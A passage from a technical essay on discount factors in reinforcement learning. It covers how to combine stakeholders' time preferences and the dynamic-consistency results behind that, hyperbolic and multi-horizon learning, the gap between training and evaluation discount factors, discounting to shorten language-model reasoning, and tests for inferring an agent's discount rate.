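The agent plans to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it makes the same plan again, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Replanning gave the hotel owners a total about 4% below the best one, but here it gives a total more than two-thirds below the best.

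Pitis asks whether any rule for combining preferences can avoid this while meeting four conditions:

- Each person's preferences, and the group's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- They are all dynamically consistent.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
- The rule works for any set of individual preferences, and every person's preferences make some difference.

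The third condition is weaker than the Pareto principle. It allows the group to go against a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent.

No rule meets all four conditions when people discount differently. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the expected utility and indifference conditions force the group's value to be a weighted sum of individual values, with the same weights in every state. Let the weights for two people be w₁ and w₂. Take two plans that start with the same action today and differ from tomorrow on, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value that the two people will see tomorrow. Today's rewards cancel out, so from today's standpoint the difference for the group is

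w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

If the group is dynamically consistent, it also has a discount factor γ_G of its own, and the same difference must equal

γ_G × (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

When the two people's interests conflict, we can mix plans at random to get two options between which the second person is indifferent and the first is not. Then D₂ is zero, and the two expressions are equal only if γ_G = γ₁. If instead only the first person is indifferent, the same argument gives γ_G = γ₂. The group's discount factor would therefore have to equal each person's, which is possible only if everyone has the same one.

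The proof assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Pitis mentions but doesn't pursue a way to avoid its conclusion. If there were an objectively correct time preference, the designer could apply it to everyone. A ministry that sets one δ for a public resource does something similar, at the expense of people's own time preferences.

### Weights that change, and who sets them

Pitis avoids the impossibility by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, the agent multiplies person i's weight by γᵢ/γ_G. In the work-and-play example, setting γ_G to 1 changes the weights from 1 and 1 to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after the first day. On the second day, playing once more and then working is worth 2.68, while working at once is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent has to remember one number per person rather than its whole history. When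 everyone's discount factor is constant, these numbers depend only on the time elapsed, so they serve the same purpose as the counter in the hotel example.

Over time, the most patient person's preferences come to dominate the agent's decisions. In the hotel example, Alice's weight doubles relative to Bob's every year, so after ten years it is 1,024 times as large. Bob may have accepted this when he signed the agreement because he cared little about income ten years away. But in the tenth year he will care about that year's income as much as Alice does, and the agent will give his preferences almost no weight.

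The problem is worse if later owners are different people. Dynamic consistency then means that the first generation's preferences determine every choice, which Pitis calls a first-period dictatorship. Giving every later generation some positive weight of its own helps only a little, because the weights have to shrink over infinitely many generations. If welfare is bounded, some finite number of early generations then determines the choice. Chichilnisky objected to discounted sums for the same reason.

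One could instead judge a policy by its average value to the planners of all days. In the work-and-play example, the best policy would then be to work every day. But playing on the first day and working from then on raises the value for the first day's planner from 3.0 to 3.2 without lowering it for any later planner, so this approach violates the Pareto principle.

Pitis proposes two compromises. Under N-step commitment, the agent follows a plan for N steps and then resets the weights. In the example it would play once every N days. The first planner loses little, since one day of play followed by 30 days of work is already worth more than always working. Historical discounting lets old weights fade gradually. Let m be a number between 0 and 1 (Pitis writes η, which the Ramsey rule uses for something else), yᵢ the weight carried over from the past, and wᵢ the weight that the current generation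 would choose. The update is

new yᵢ = m × yᵢγᵢ/γ_G + (1−m) × wᵢ

At m = 1 the agent follows its first plan forever, and at m = 0 it starts over at every step. Pitis tested this on a version of the example in which tastes change: over the first ten days, the wish to play every day is replaced by a wish to play once every ten days, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| m | What the agent does | Value to the first planner |
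|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

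At m = 0.98, the first planner loses less than 0.1% of the value, and later planners eventually get the policy they want. This result comes from a problem in which every day offers the same two options. In a fishery, the first generation can deplete the stock before anyone else's weight has grown, and changing the weights later can't restore it. The axioms don't determine m, so someone has to decide how quickly an old agreement should lose its influence. Like γ, m depends on the length of a step. At 0.98, an old weight loses half of its extra influence after about 34 steps, which could be a month or a generation.

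### What the economic proposals give up

Economists have known about this conflict for decades. Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, credit Marglin (1963) and Feldstein (1964) with showing how hard it is to combine many different exponential discounters into one. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, write that Feldstein also wanted to take future generations into account, unlike Marglin.

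Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv gave the conflict a sharp form in 2015. Suppose that everyone discounts exponentially, the planner does too, and the planner agrees whenever all the people alive agree. Then the planner must copy one person and ignore the rest. Feng and Ke give a short argument for the case in which everyone enjoys the same things. If the planner gives one person the weight ω and the other 1−ω, a single factor γ has to satisfy both

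ωγ₁ + (1−ω)γ₂ = γ

ωγ₁² + (1−ω)γ₂² = γ²

If two discount factors differ, the weighted average of their squares is larger than the square of their weighted average, so this works only if ω is 0 or 1. With equal weights, Alice's and Bob's factors average 0.5, and the square of that is 0.25, but the squares of their factors average 0.278.

That gap can make an agent with an averaged factor reject something everyone wants. Suppose a deal pays each owner $24,000 now, costs each $100,000 next year and pays each $100,000 the year after. Alice and Bob each value it at about $1,800, but an agent with a factor of 1/2 values it at −$1,000 and turns it down. We can construct such a deal for any single factor between theirs.

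Feng and Ke avoid the dictator by weakening the unanimity condition. Their planner must follow a preference only when everyone in every present and future generation shares it, so it may overrule people alive now if their successors would object. The planner can then use a constant discount factor and give every person some weight, provided the factor is high enough. If people's tastes differ enough that nobody's is a mixture of the others', the factor must be higher than that of the most patient person.

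Suppose Alice and Bob stand for two families in which each generation lives for one year and cares about its successors. If the planner's discount factor is 0.7, the planner must give a benefit to Bob's family next year 0.7 times the weight of the same benefit this year. Today's Bob's concern for his successor accounts for 0.33 of this 0.7, so the planner must give the successor's own interest a weight of 0.37. For Alice's family, the corresponding numbers are 0.67 and 0.03. If the planner's factor were below 2/3, the planner would have to give Alice's successor a negative weight.

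Feng and Ke conclude that this can justify a discount rate near zero. They argue persuasively that a planner who counts future people for their own sake should be more patient than people who count them only out of altruism. But the exact bound is sensitive to small differences in tastes. If 999 villagers discount at 5% and one at 0.1%, the planner's rate must be below 0.1%. If the same villagers all had identical tastes and the horizon were finite, any rate below 5% would do. A tiny difference in tastes is then enough to lower the bound from 5% to 0.1%.

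Billot and Qu weaken unanimity differently, because they think people can agree for incompatible reasons. In their example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. Ana values the early years at 1.96 and the later ones at −2, while Bob values them at −1.9 and 18. Ana's discount factor is 0.99 and Bob's is 0.1, so the discounted total is −0.02 for her and −0.1 for him, and neither wants a child. Yet with equal weights, their average values are 0.03 for the early years and 8 for the later ones, so the household would gain from having a child at any discount factor.

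They therefore require society to follow a unanimous preference only if it survives when people swap discount factors. Society's discount function is then an average of the individual ones, so its discount factor isn't constant. To get a constant factor, Billot and Qu apply the requirement only to choices that differ in the first two periods, and add that postponing two options equally must not change their ranking. The resulting factor is a weighted average of the individual factors. This is the best available defence of averaging, but it means accepting that the agent may reject the $24,000 deal.

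It is also strange to tell Ana and Bob to have a child that neither wants. Swapping discount factors makes sense if they are estimates, such as survival probabilities, because people can learn from each other's estimates. But if a discount factor expresses what someone cares about, Ana has no reason to judge her own life by Bob's impatience.

| Approach | What it gives up | What happens to the hotel |
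|---|---|---|
| Copy one person | Everyone else's preferences | Expands at once (Alice) or never (Bob) |
| Add values from a fixed starting date (Bahmani and colleagues, and Pitis's changing weights) | Using the same rule at every date | Expands after two years |
| Add values and replan every year | Dynamic consistency | Never expands |
| Count later generations directly (Feng and Ke) | Unanimity among people alive now | Expands at once |
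| Average the factors (Billot and Qu) | Unanimity over longer plans and for incompatible reasons | Never expands, with equal weights |

The row for Feng and Ke assumes an endless series of owners, which requires a factor above 2/3. For a fixed group of living people, adding values from an agreed date seems the best of these options, because it never rejects a plan that they all prefer at the outset. If the decision also affects people not yet born, the designer should include them as stakeholders in their own right rather than rely on the present group's concern for them.

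### Uncertainty about the right rate

The same mathematics applies when one person is unsure which discount rate is right, with probabilities in place of the weights on people. Weitzman is the economist best known for this argument. If yearly rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely to be correct, the expected weight of a benefit t years away is the average of 1/1.01ᵗ and 1/1.07ᵗ.

| Years ahead | Expected weight | Equivalent constant yearly rate |
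|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

The equivalent rate starts near the average of 4% and falls towards 1% over longer horizons. If 7% is correct, a benefit a century away has almost no weight, so nearly all of its expected weight comes from the possibility that 1% is correct. Discounting at the average of 4% would give the benefit a weight of only 0.02.

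This changes the decision in the fishery from depleting to conserving. At the average rate of 4%, depleting is worth 150 million and conserving 130 million. Averaging the values at 1% and 7% instead gives 214 million for depleting and 291 million for conserving. Official schedules of declining discount rates are partly based on this reasoning.

Whether an agent should restart a declining schedule when it replans depends on what the uncertainty is about. Suppose γ is a survival probability and the fishery's yearly risk of closure is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. If the fishery is still open after 50 years, the probability that the risk is 1% rises from 50% to about 96%. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its survival probability for every year the fishery stays open, just as Pitis's rule multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. An agent that learns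 from survival therefore keeps to its plan. Resetting the probabilities to 50% every year would ignore the evidence that the fishery has survived.

But if 1% and 7% are rival moral views about time preference, the survival of the fishery is not evidence for either. The only reason to shift weight towards the 1% view is to keep to the original plan. A later generation that finds both views equally plausible could reasonably object to that shift.

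### Learning several horizons at once

When γ is an uncertain survival probability, the right weights can take a form that ordinary algorithms can't learn directly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, start from a result by the biologist Peter Sozou. A known risk λ per unit of time gives ordinary exponential discounting, with γ = e^(−λ). If λ is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving is

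1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls quickly at first and slowly later. If the risk is uncertain with a mean of 1% a year, a reward 1,000 years away keeps 9% of its weight, whereas a known risk of 1% a year would leave 0.005%. Psychologists have observed similar discounting in people and animals. For example, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would wait from day 365 to day 366 for the extra $100,000.

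The usual Bellman equation needs a constant factor, so it doesn't work for these weights. However, a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential ones:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

The hyperbolic value of an action under a given policy is therefore the same weighted average of its exponential values. Fedus and colleagues approximate this average with a finite set of discount factors. One neural network processes the situation, and each discount factor has its own small output layer, which estimates the value using the ordinary Bellman equation. The agent multiplies the estimates by their weights, adds them up and picks the action with the highest total.

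They tested the method on a simple problem in which the agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i, and the risk of dying on the way varies between attempts. The hyperbolic agent's value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. The advantage was smaller when the agent's assumption about the risk was wrong. With risks drawn from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for an agent with a single factor of 0.975. The agent with that factor had also chosen the right path in the original test, so the method improved the value estimates more than the choice of path.

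The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 Atari games, but an agent that learned all the horizons and acted on a single discount factor did nearly as well. The benefit evidently came from learning several horizons, which gave the network more to learn from, rather than from acting on hyperbolic weights. The result is still encouraging for a designer with several stakeholders, because it shows that one network can estimate values for many discount factors at once. Each stakeholder could have an output layer with their own discount factor and rewards.

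The averaging formula is valid only if every layer estimates the value of the same policy. If each owner's layer in the hotel example assumed that the agent would follow that owner's preferred plan from next year on, waiting would score 10.33 for Alice and 4.50 for Bob. No actual plan can achieve that total of 14.83. Expanding now would score 13 in total, so the agent would keep waiting and never expand.

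### Putting the date into the state

The year that a declining schedule requires in the state also lets an agent carry out a plan that adds several people's values. If D(t) is the weight of a reward t years after the plan began, the Bellman equation becomes

V(state, t) = the largest, over all actions, of [ reward now + D(t+1)/D(t) × expected V(next state, t+1) ]

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the yearly factor D(t+1)/D(t) rises from 0.962 in the first year to 0.982 after 30 years and 0.990 after 100. Once the factor has almost stopped changing, the designer can treat it as constant, solve the remaining infinite horizon as an ordinary discounted problem, and work backwards to the present. A two-state fishery with 200 separate years has only 400 combinations of state and year, so this takes little computation. For a larger problem, the designer can give the year to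 a neural network as an extra input.

If stakeholders receive different rewards, one D(t) isn't enough. The reward in year t should be the sum of everyone's rewards, each multiplied by that person's starting weight and by γᵢᵗ, with no further discounting. In the hotel example, this makes the agent wait exactly two years and then expand, however often it recalculates.

The agent must take the year from a calendar that software updates don't reset. If an update in the second year reset the hotel agent's count to zero, the agent would postpone the expansion by another two years, and Bob would have good reason to ask for frequent updates. Resetting the count can be legitimate when new people have joined or a generation has passed, but that is a decision about whose preferences to include. The stakeholders should agree at the start which events allow a reset and who can order one.

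## Training with one discount factor and judging by another

The discount factor the parties agree on is often not the one that trains an agent best, so many designers train with a lower one. This is reasonable if they judge the finished agent by the agreed factor, but the training factor can also replace the agreed one without anybody deciding that it should. If the fishery's managers agree on 0.98 and the programmer trains at 0.95, even an agent that learns perfectly will deplete the stock.

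### Why a lower factor often learns better

Learning is slower when γ is close to 1. Each round of Bellman updates may shrink errors only by a factor of γ, so cutting an error to 1% of its original size can take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. A γ close to 1 also magnifies mistakes in the data. If the agent overestimates the fishery's yearly income by 0.1 million, it overestimates the value of conserving by 1 million at γ = 0.9 and by 10 million at γ = 0.99.

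*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explained why planning with a lower discount factor can lead to a better policy even when computing time is unlimited. The agent in the paper estimates transition probabilities from limited data, plans with one discount factor, and is then judged by another. At γ = 0, it picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the estimated transitions can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on the transitions, and the agent is more likely to overfit by choosing a policy that fits only chance patterns in its data. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number of policies that could be best grows from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024. A follow-up, *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found that this number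 seems to grow gradually, so larger cuts in γ limit overfitting more.

Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much value the agent loses. Let γ_e be the factor used for judging, R the largest possible reward, N the number of samples of each action in each state, and M the number of candidate policies at the training factor γ. With n states, k actions and non-negative rewards, the loss is at most

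(γ_e − γ)R / [(1−γ_e)(1−γ)] + [2R/(1−γ)²] × √( ln(2nkM/p) / 2N )

except with probability p. The first term is the cost of a horizon that is too short, and it disappears when γ equals γ_e. The second is the cost of limited data, which rises with γ and falls as N grows. The best training factor therefore lies somewhere in between and moves towards γ_e as data accumulate.

When γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 90R. No policy can earn more than 100R in total, so the theorem rules out few possible losses.

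In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions and judged every policy at a discount factor of 0.99. For each problem they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps, and tried 11 discount factors for training. The best training factor rose with the amount of data but on average stayed below 0.65. This result doesn't apply to the fishery, where depletion is permanent. In the random problems, every action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so its effects soon fade. At γ = 0.65, depleting the fishery is worth 104 million and conserving it is worth 14 million.

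Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed exactly what a lower factor does in temporal-difference learning. This method moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Training at γ produces the same sequence of estimates as training at γ_e with three changes: multiply the rewards by γ_e/γ, multiply the learning rate by γ/γ_e, and add a penalty of λV² for each estimated value V, where

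λ = (γ_e − γ) / (2γ)

Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and use it to stop a model from fitting noise. It shrinks large values the most. At γ = 0.99, conserving the fishery has the largest value, so lowering γ to 0.95 shrinks that value far more than the value of depleting it, and depleting then ranks higher.

Amit and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 random four-by-four grids. A lower γ greatly improved the value estimates when data were scarce, but helped less when the data covered the states unevenly or the process moved quickly between states. Keeping γ at 0.99 and adding an ordinary penalty on the size of the model's parameters worked about as well. The team also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps, with 20 random seeds per setting, and judged them by undiscounted reward. The best γ was around 0.99 at 200,000 steps and generally lower with less training.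 On the robots, the parameter penalty sometimes did better than a lower γ and sometimes worse.

The finding about the ordinary penalty is more useful to a designer with a long intended horizon, because the penalty can limit overfitting without changing how much later rewards count. This matters most for a slow process such as a fishery, because a short record of it is unrepresentative and its effects last a long time.

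Later papers identified other conditions that affect the best planning horizon. *POMRL* (2022) found that it lengthens when the agent has more data or starts with good prior knowledge of the transitions. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) concluded that a shorter horizon may help especially when the agent can't observe the full state. Fishery managers are in that position, since they estimate the stock from catches and surveys. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only how many steps an already trained agent planned ahead with its learned model. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the agent's usual setting, because prediction errors compound. These findings all concern limits on what an agent knows, observes or can predict, so none is a reason to care less about later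 people.

### When tuning by score selects a short horizon

Tuning can push γ far down, as it did in a study of brain imaging. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) trained about 7,400 models to trace nerve fibres through brain scans. They searched over discount factors and other settings and kept the combination with the highest share of traced fibres that connected the right regions. For most agents, the chosen γ was between 0.5 and 0.85. With steps of 0.75 millimetres, these values give effective horizons of 1.5 to 5 millimetres, although the study discarded any fibre shorter than 20 millimetres.

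Théberge and colleagues suggest a faulty reward as one explanation. The agent earned reward at every step for following the local fibre direction, so it could gain by turning round and looping inside the brain's white matter. Turning lost it some reward at first, and a low γ discounted the later gains too heavily to make up for that loss. They call the reward a poor proxy for good tracing and recommend changing it.

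The researchers selected models by the outcome they cared about, so training with a low γ worked. But the low γ was partly compensating for a mistake in the reward. If a designer used a low γ this way to manage a public resource, the agent might stop exploiting the faulty reward but also stop preparing for the next generation. It is better to correct the reward and then tune γ again.

Selection can also favor the wrong agent when the test is too short. Suppose the programmer compares fishery agents by total income over 20 years. Depleting the fishery earns 138 million and conserving it earns 100 million, so the programmer keeps an agent trained with a discount factor below the switching point of 0.969. Any undiscounted test shorter than 33 years favors depletion.

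### The missing weight on later decisions

Even when the programmer enters the intended factor, the algorithm may not optimise the intended return. Policy-gradient methods include many of the most widely used algorithms. To raise a discounted return, they should adjust the action probabilities in the direction of the expected sum, over all steps t, of

γᵗ × (the change that makes the chosen action more likely) × (the discounted value of that action)

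The factor γ discounts the rewards that follow a decision when the action's value is computed, and γᵗ discounts the decision itself for coming late. Most modern implementations omit γᵗ. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) attributes this to stability and lower variance. Omitting γᵗ gives a decision in year 50 a weight of 1 instead of the 0.36 it should have at γ = 0.98.

If every state has its own parameters, omitting γᵗ only changes how fast the agent learns in each state. When states share parameters, as in a neural network, it can also change which policy the agent learns. The fleet that must use the same net in both fishing grounds is an example. If γ = 0.5 and the fleet starts in the south, the fine net has the higher discounted value. With γᵗ, the southern decisions get a total weight of 4/3 and the northern ones 2/3. The fine net gains 2 million in the south and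 loses 3 million in the north, so the update favours it by 4/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 3, or about 0.67 million. Without γᵗ, the two grounds count equally over a long run, and the update favours the coarse net. The fleet ends up with the policy that has the higher average reward, though nobody chose average reward as the criterion.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the update without γᵗ need not be the gradient of any function, so the algorithm may not be maximizing any objective. In their worst example, γ is 0 and the agent must use the same action probabilities at both decisions. Action A's immediate reward is 2 higher than B's at the first decision and 4 lower at the second, where A also leads to a far larger later reward. Always choosing A yields a total of 99, and always choosing B yields −99. A is also best by the discounted measure, which counts only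 the first reward. But the algorithm gives both decisions full weight and counts only their immediate rewards, so it converges to B, the worst policy by either measure.

This affects an agent much less when its γ is near 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the update without γᵗ differs from the gradient of the undiscounted return by an amount at most proportional to 1−γ. A designer who rejects time preference may accept that difference, but one who intends to discount at 2% a year gets an agent that gives later decisions more weight than intended.

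The problem is easy to miss because the literature seldom mentions it. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms in a popular software library and the papers that introduced them, and found that only one paper acknowledged the omission. In October 2026 they corrected some of the mathematics in their own paper but kept the main result and the counterexamples.

A designer can restore γᵗ in the code, or put the year into the state and the intended weights into the rewards, as in the hotel example. Both changes bring back the noise that programmers wanted to avoid. With γᵗ restored, a decision in year 200 has a weight of only 0.018, so the agent learns very little about it. Leaving the code alone and checking the finished policy under the intended weighting can be a sensible alternative.

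### What a time limit leaves out

A simulation has to end, and everything after the last step gets zero weight unless the designer adds a value for it. For a steady stream of benefits, stopping after T steps drops a share γᵀ of the total weight. Stopping after 100 steps drops about 13% at γ = 0.98, 37% at 0.99, and 90% at 0.999. A higher γ therefore needs a longer simulation, or the cutoff removes much of the extra weight it gives to the future.

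Suppose the managers intend a yearly factor of 0.98 and the simulation stops after 50 years.

| | Conserve (millions) | Deplete at once (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 years only | 159 | 162 |
| Unlimited future | 250 | 198 |

An agent that must follow the same rule every year now depletes the stock, even though its discount factor is correct. If the state includes the year, the agent instead conserves for 49 years and empties the fishery in year 50, because the simulation ends after that year. This policy scores 194 million.

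As with the reservoir, the remedy is a final reward for the state the agent leaves behind. Under the intended factor, a stocked fishery is worth 250 million at that date and a depleted one 100 million. Multiplying these values by 0.98⁵⁰ and adding them to the earlier discounted rewards restores the totals of 250 million and 198 million. The estimates don't have to be exact, because a full stock only has to be worth 97 million more than an empty one to stop the agent from emptying the fishery in the last year, and the intended difference is 150 million.

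Many algorithms can estimate this final value themselves, but the software has to distinguish a cut-off from a real ending. The algorithm should add γ times the estimated value of the next state when the simulation merely stops, and nothing when the fishery closes for good. Code that treats both cases as endings trains the agent as if the fishery closed for good in year 50.

Planners can use the same method. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds the rewards from the next few steps to an estimate of the long-term value after them. On a steering task, planning 5 steps ahead did much better than planning 1 step ahead, but planning 9 steps ahead did no better than 5 in the end. A planner can therefore look only a few steps ahead and still account for long-term rewards, as long as its estimate of long-term value reflects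 the intended weights.

### Discounting in language-model training

Developers who train a language model to solve mathematics problems usually give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each step is a token, which is a word or part of a word. With γ = 1, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model reasons for 100 tokens or 10,000, and such training can make responses longer and more expensive.

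Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to shorten the reasoning. Their reward is

γᴷ × (reward for a correct answer) + (reward for correct formatting)

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The theory behind it is Blackwell optimality. If the policies under consideration are finitely many and γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers. If γ is too low, the model gains by giving up accuracy. Suppose a short answer is right 90% of the time and an answer with 100 more tokens is always right. The longer answer earns more only if γ¹⁰⁰ is above 0.9, which requires a γ above about 0.9989.

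Ayoub and colleagues therefore looked for the γ furthest from 1 at which training accuracy still matched that of a model trained without discounting. Some of their results are:

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Mean tokens without | Mean tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
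| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 37% shorter in these tests, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. The average number of AIME problems solved rose from 4.2 to 5.8, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Both models lost a little accuracy on the olympiad problems. This may be chance, but a designer who matches average accuracy should still check whether accuracy falls on the hardest questions.

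When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes saved tokens by leaving out formatting tags or dropping zeros from long numbers. They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because large updates could teach it to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

Here γ sets how much less a reward counts for each token of delay. All the effects fall within one response, so the choice of γ is mostly technical. It also can't be used to infer how the model would weigh the interests of people in fifty years. At γ = 0.9999, the half-life is 6,931 tokens, which doesn't correspond to any number of years. Some language-model agents that act over several steps, such as the shopping agents in *Back to the Definition*, do train with a lower factor, but those steps aren't years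 either. Anyone who wants to know how a language model would discount the future in a decision about a fishery has to test its decisions.

### Selecting the agent under the intended weighting

The designer should write down the intended weighting, including the length of a step, before any training starts. The training factor can then vary freely, along with the learning rate and the size of the network. After training several agents at each factor, the designer scores all of them on the same simulated futures with

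r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ × (estimated value of the final state)

where γ is now the intended factor for every agent. If the intended weights don't follow a single factor, as with a declining schedule, the designer uses those weights instead.

Suppose the managers intend 0.98 and the programmer has three agents.

| Training factor | What the agent does | Return at its own factor (millions) | Return at 0.98 (millions) |
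|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Depletes | 138 | 198 |
| 0.97 | Conserves | 167 | 250 |
| 0.99 | Depletes, because training failed | 298 | 198 |

Someone who compared the agents' returns, each calculated with the discount factor used to train that agent, would choose the last agent. That agent is further from what the managers want than its high discount factor suggests. Under the intended weighting, the agent trained at 0.97 is the best choice.

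When the designer has recorded data but no simulator, they can choose the training factor by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues split each data set into three parts, used two to plan a policy at each candidate factor, and scored each policy on the third using a factor of 0.99. For each amount of data, this came close to the best fixed factor. They warn that a small validation set can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is, because a model built from few observations contains less randomness than the real process. The risk is greater for a fishery, since a few decades of records may not include a collapse.

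The final value is often the least certain part of the score, so the designer should repeat the comparison with a low and a high estimate. If the two estimates lead to different choices of agent, a longer simulation or a better ecological model would help more than further tuning.

Sometimes every factor that trains stably lies below the switching point. More data can't help then, because an agent that perfectly maximises the return at 0.95 still depletes the stock. The designer can raise γ gradually during training, which Amit and colleagues report some large projects do, or train at the intended factor with an ordinary penalty against overfitting. Pitis's theorem shows that adjusting the rewards can also make an agent trained at 0.9 behave as if its factor were 0.99. If none of this works, the designer can remove the irreversible action and leave that decision to people.

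### Testing a trained agent with paired choices

The score shows how well an agent does on average, but an outsider may want to know what trade-offs it makes. The direct test is to offer it a choice between an earlier and a later benefit and vary the amounts until its choice changes. If 100 units now and B units after d years are equally attractive, the agent behaves as if its yearly factor were

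γ = (100/B)^(1/d)

An agent that switches when B reaches 122 at a delay of ten years has an annual discount factor of about 0.98. The tester should repeat this at several delays, because an agent with a constant factor of 0.98 would switch at about 275 when the delay is fifty years. If the agent switches at 180 instead, its implied discount rate over that delay is about 1.2% a year, so it doesn't discount at a constant rate.

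In the fishery, the tester can vary X, the income in the year of depletion. If the agent starts to deplete when X exceeds some amount, its factor is

γ = (X − 5)/(X − 2)

With the intended discount factor of 0.98, the switch should come at 152 million. If it comes at 62 million, the agent behaves as if its factor were 0.95, which means a yearly discount rate of 5.3% instead of the 2% the managers intended.

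The test works only if the agent observes the amounts offered. An agent trained with a single fixed windfall of 100 million can't respond to an offer of 62 million, so the designer has to include the amounts in the state and vary them during training. The designer could instead retrain the agent for each amount, but that would test the training procedure rather than the agent in use. Amounts and delays should stay within the range used in training, since a neural network's choices outside it may be arbitrary. Agents trained with different random seeds will switch at different points, and the tester should report the spread.

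For a language model, the tester can describe the two options in words, then repeat the question with different wording and with the options in reverse order. If the answer changes with the order, it is not evidence of a stable time preference. A model that prefers $100 now to $110 in five years may be allowing for interest or inflation, so questions about healthy years of life, with equal certainty and similar recipients, come closer to measuring δ. Giving the model control of a simulated fishery is also useful, because its advice about future generations may not match the catch it sets.

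### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the discount factor

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. The same approach may not recover γ, because different combinations of rewards and discount factors can produce identical behaviour. The fishery agent with the original rewards and a γ of 0.99 makes the same choices as the one with adjusted rewards and a γ of 0.9, so observing those choices cannot distinguish the two agents.

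Knowing the rewards narrows the range of discount factors that could explain an agent's behavior, but seldom narrows it to one. An agent that conserves the original fishery could have any factor above 0.969. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's three-action example, an agent that takes action 1 could have a factor below 1/4 or above 1/2, so it might be very impatient or very patient. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal and faces no risks along the way, the shortest path is best at every γ between 0 and 1, so its route can't be used to infer γ.

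Beliefs about risk cause another ambiguity. An agent that discounts at 2% and expects a 1% yearly chance of closure behaves like one that discounts at 3% and expects the fishery to last forever. If rewards are in money, a measured rate of 3.5% with growth of 2% would fit either δ = 1.5% and η = 1 or δ = 0 and η = 1.75. Failed training can also look like impatience, as with the agent trained at 0.99 that depleted the stock.

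Paired choices avoid some of these problems because the tester sets the amounts, the delays and the chance that each benefit arrives. The tester can vary risk and delay separately to distinguish an agent that responds to the risk of closure from one that discounts later benefits. To separate δ from η, the tester also needs choices between richer and poorer people at the same date. An outsider who can only observe the agent should report every combination of rewards, risks and discount factors that fits its behaviour, and ask the designer for the rewards.
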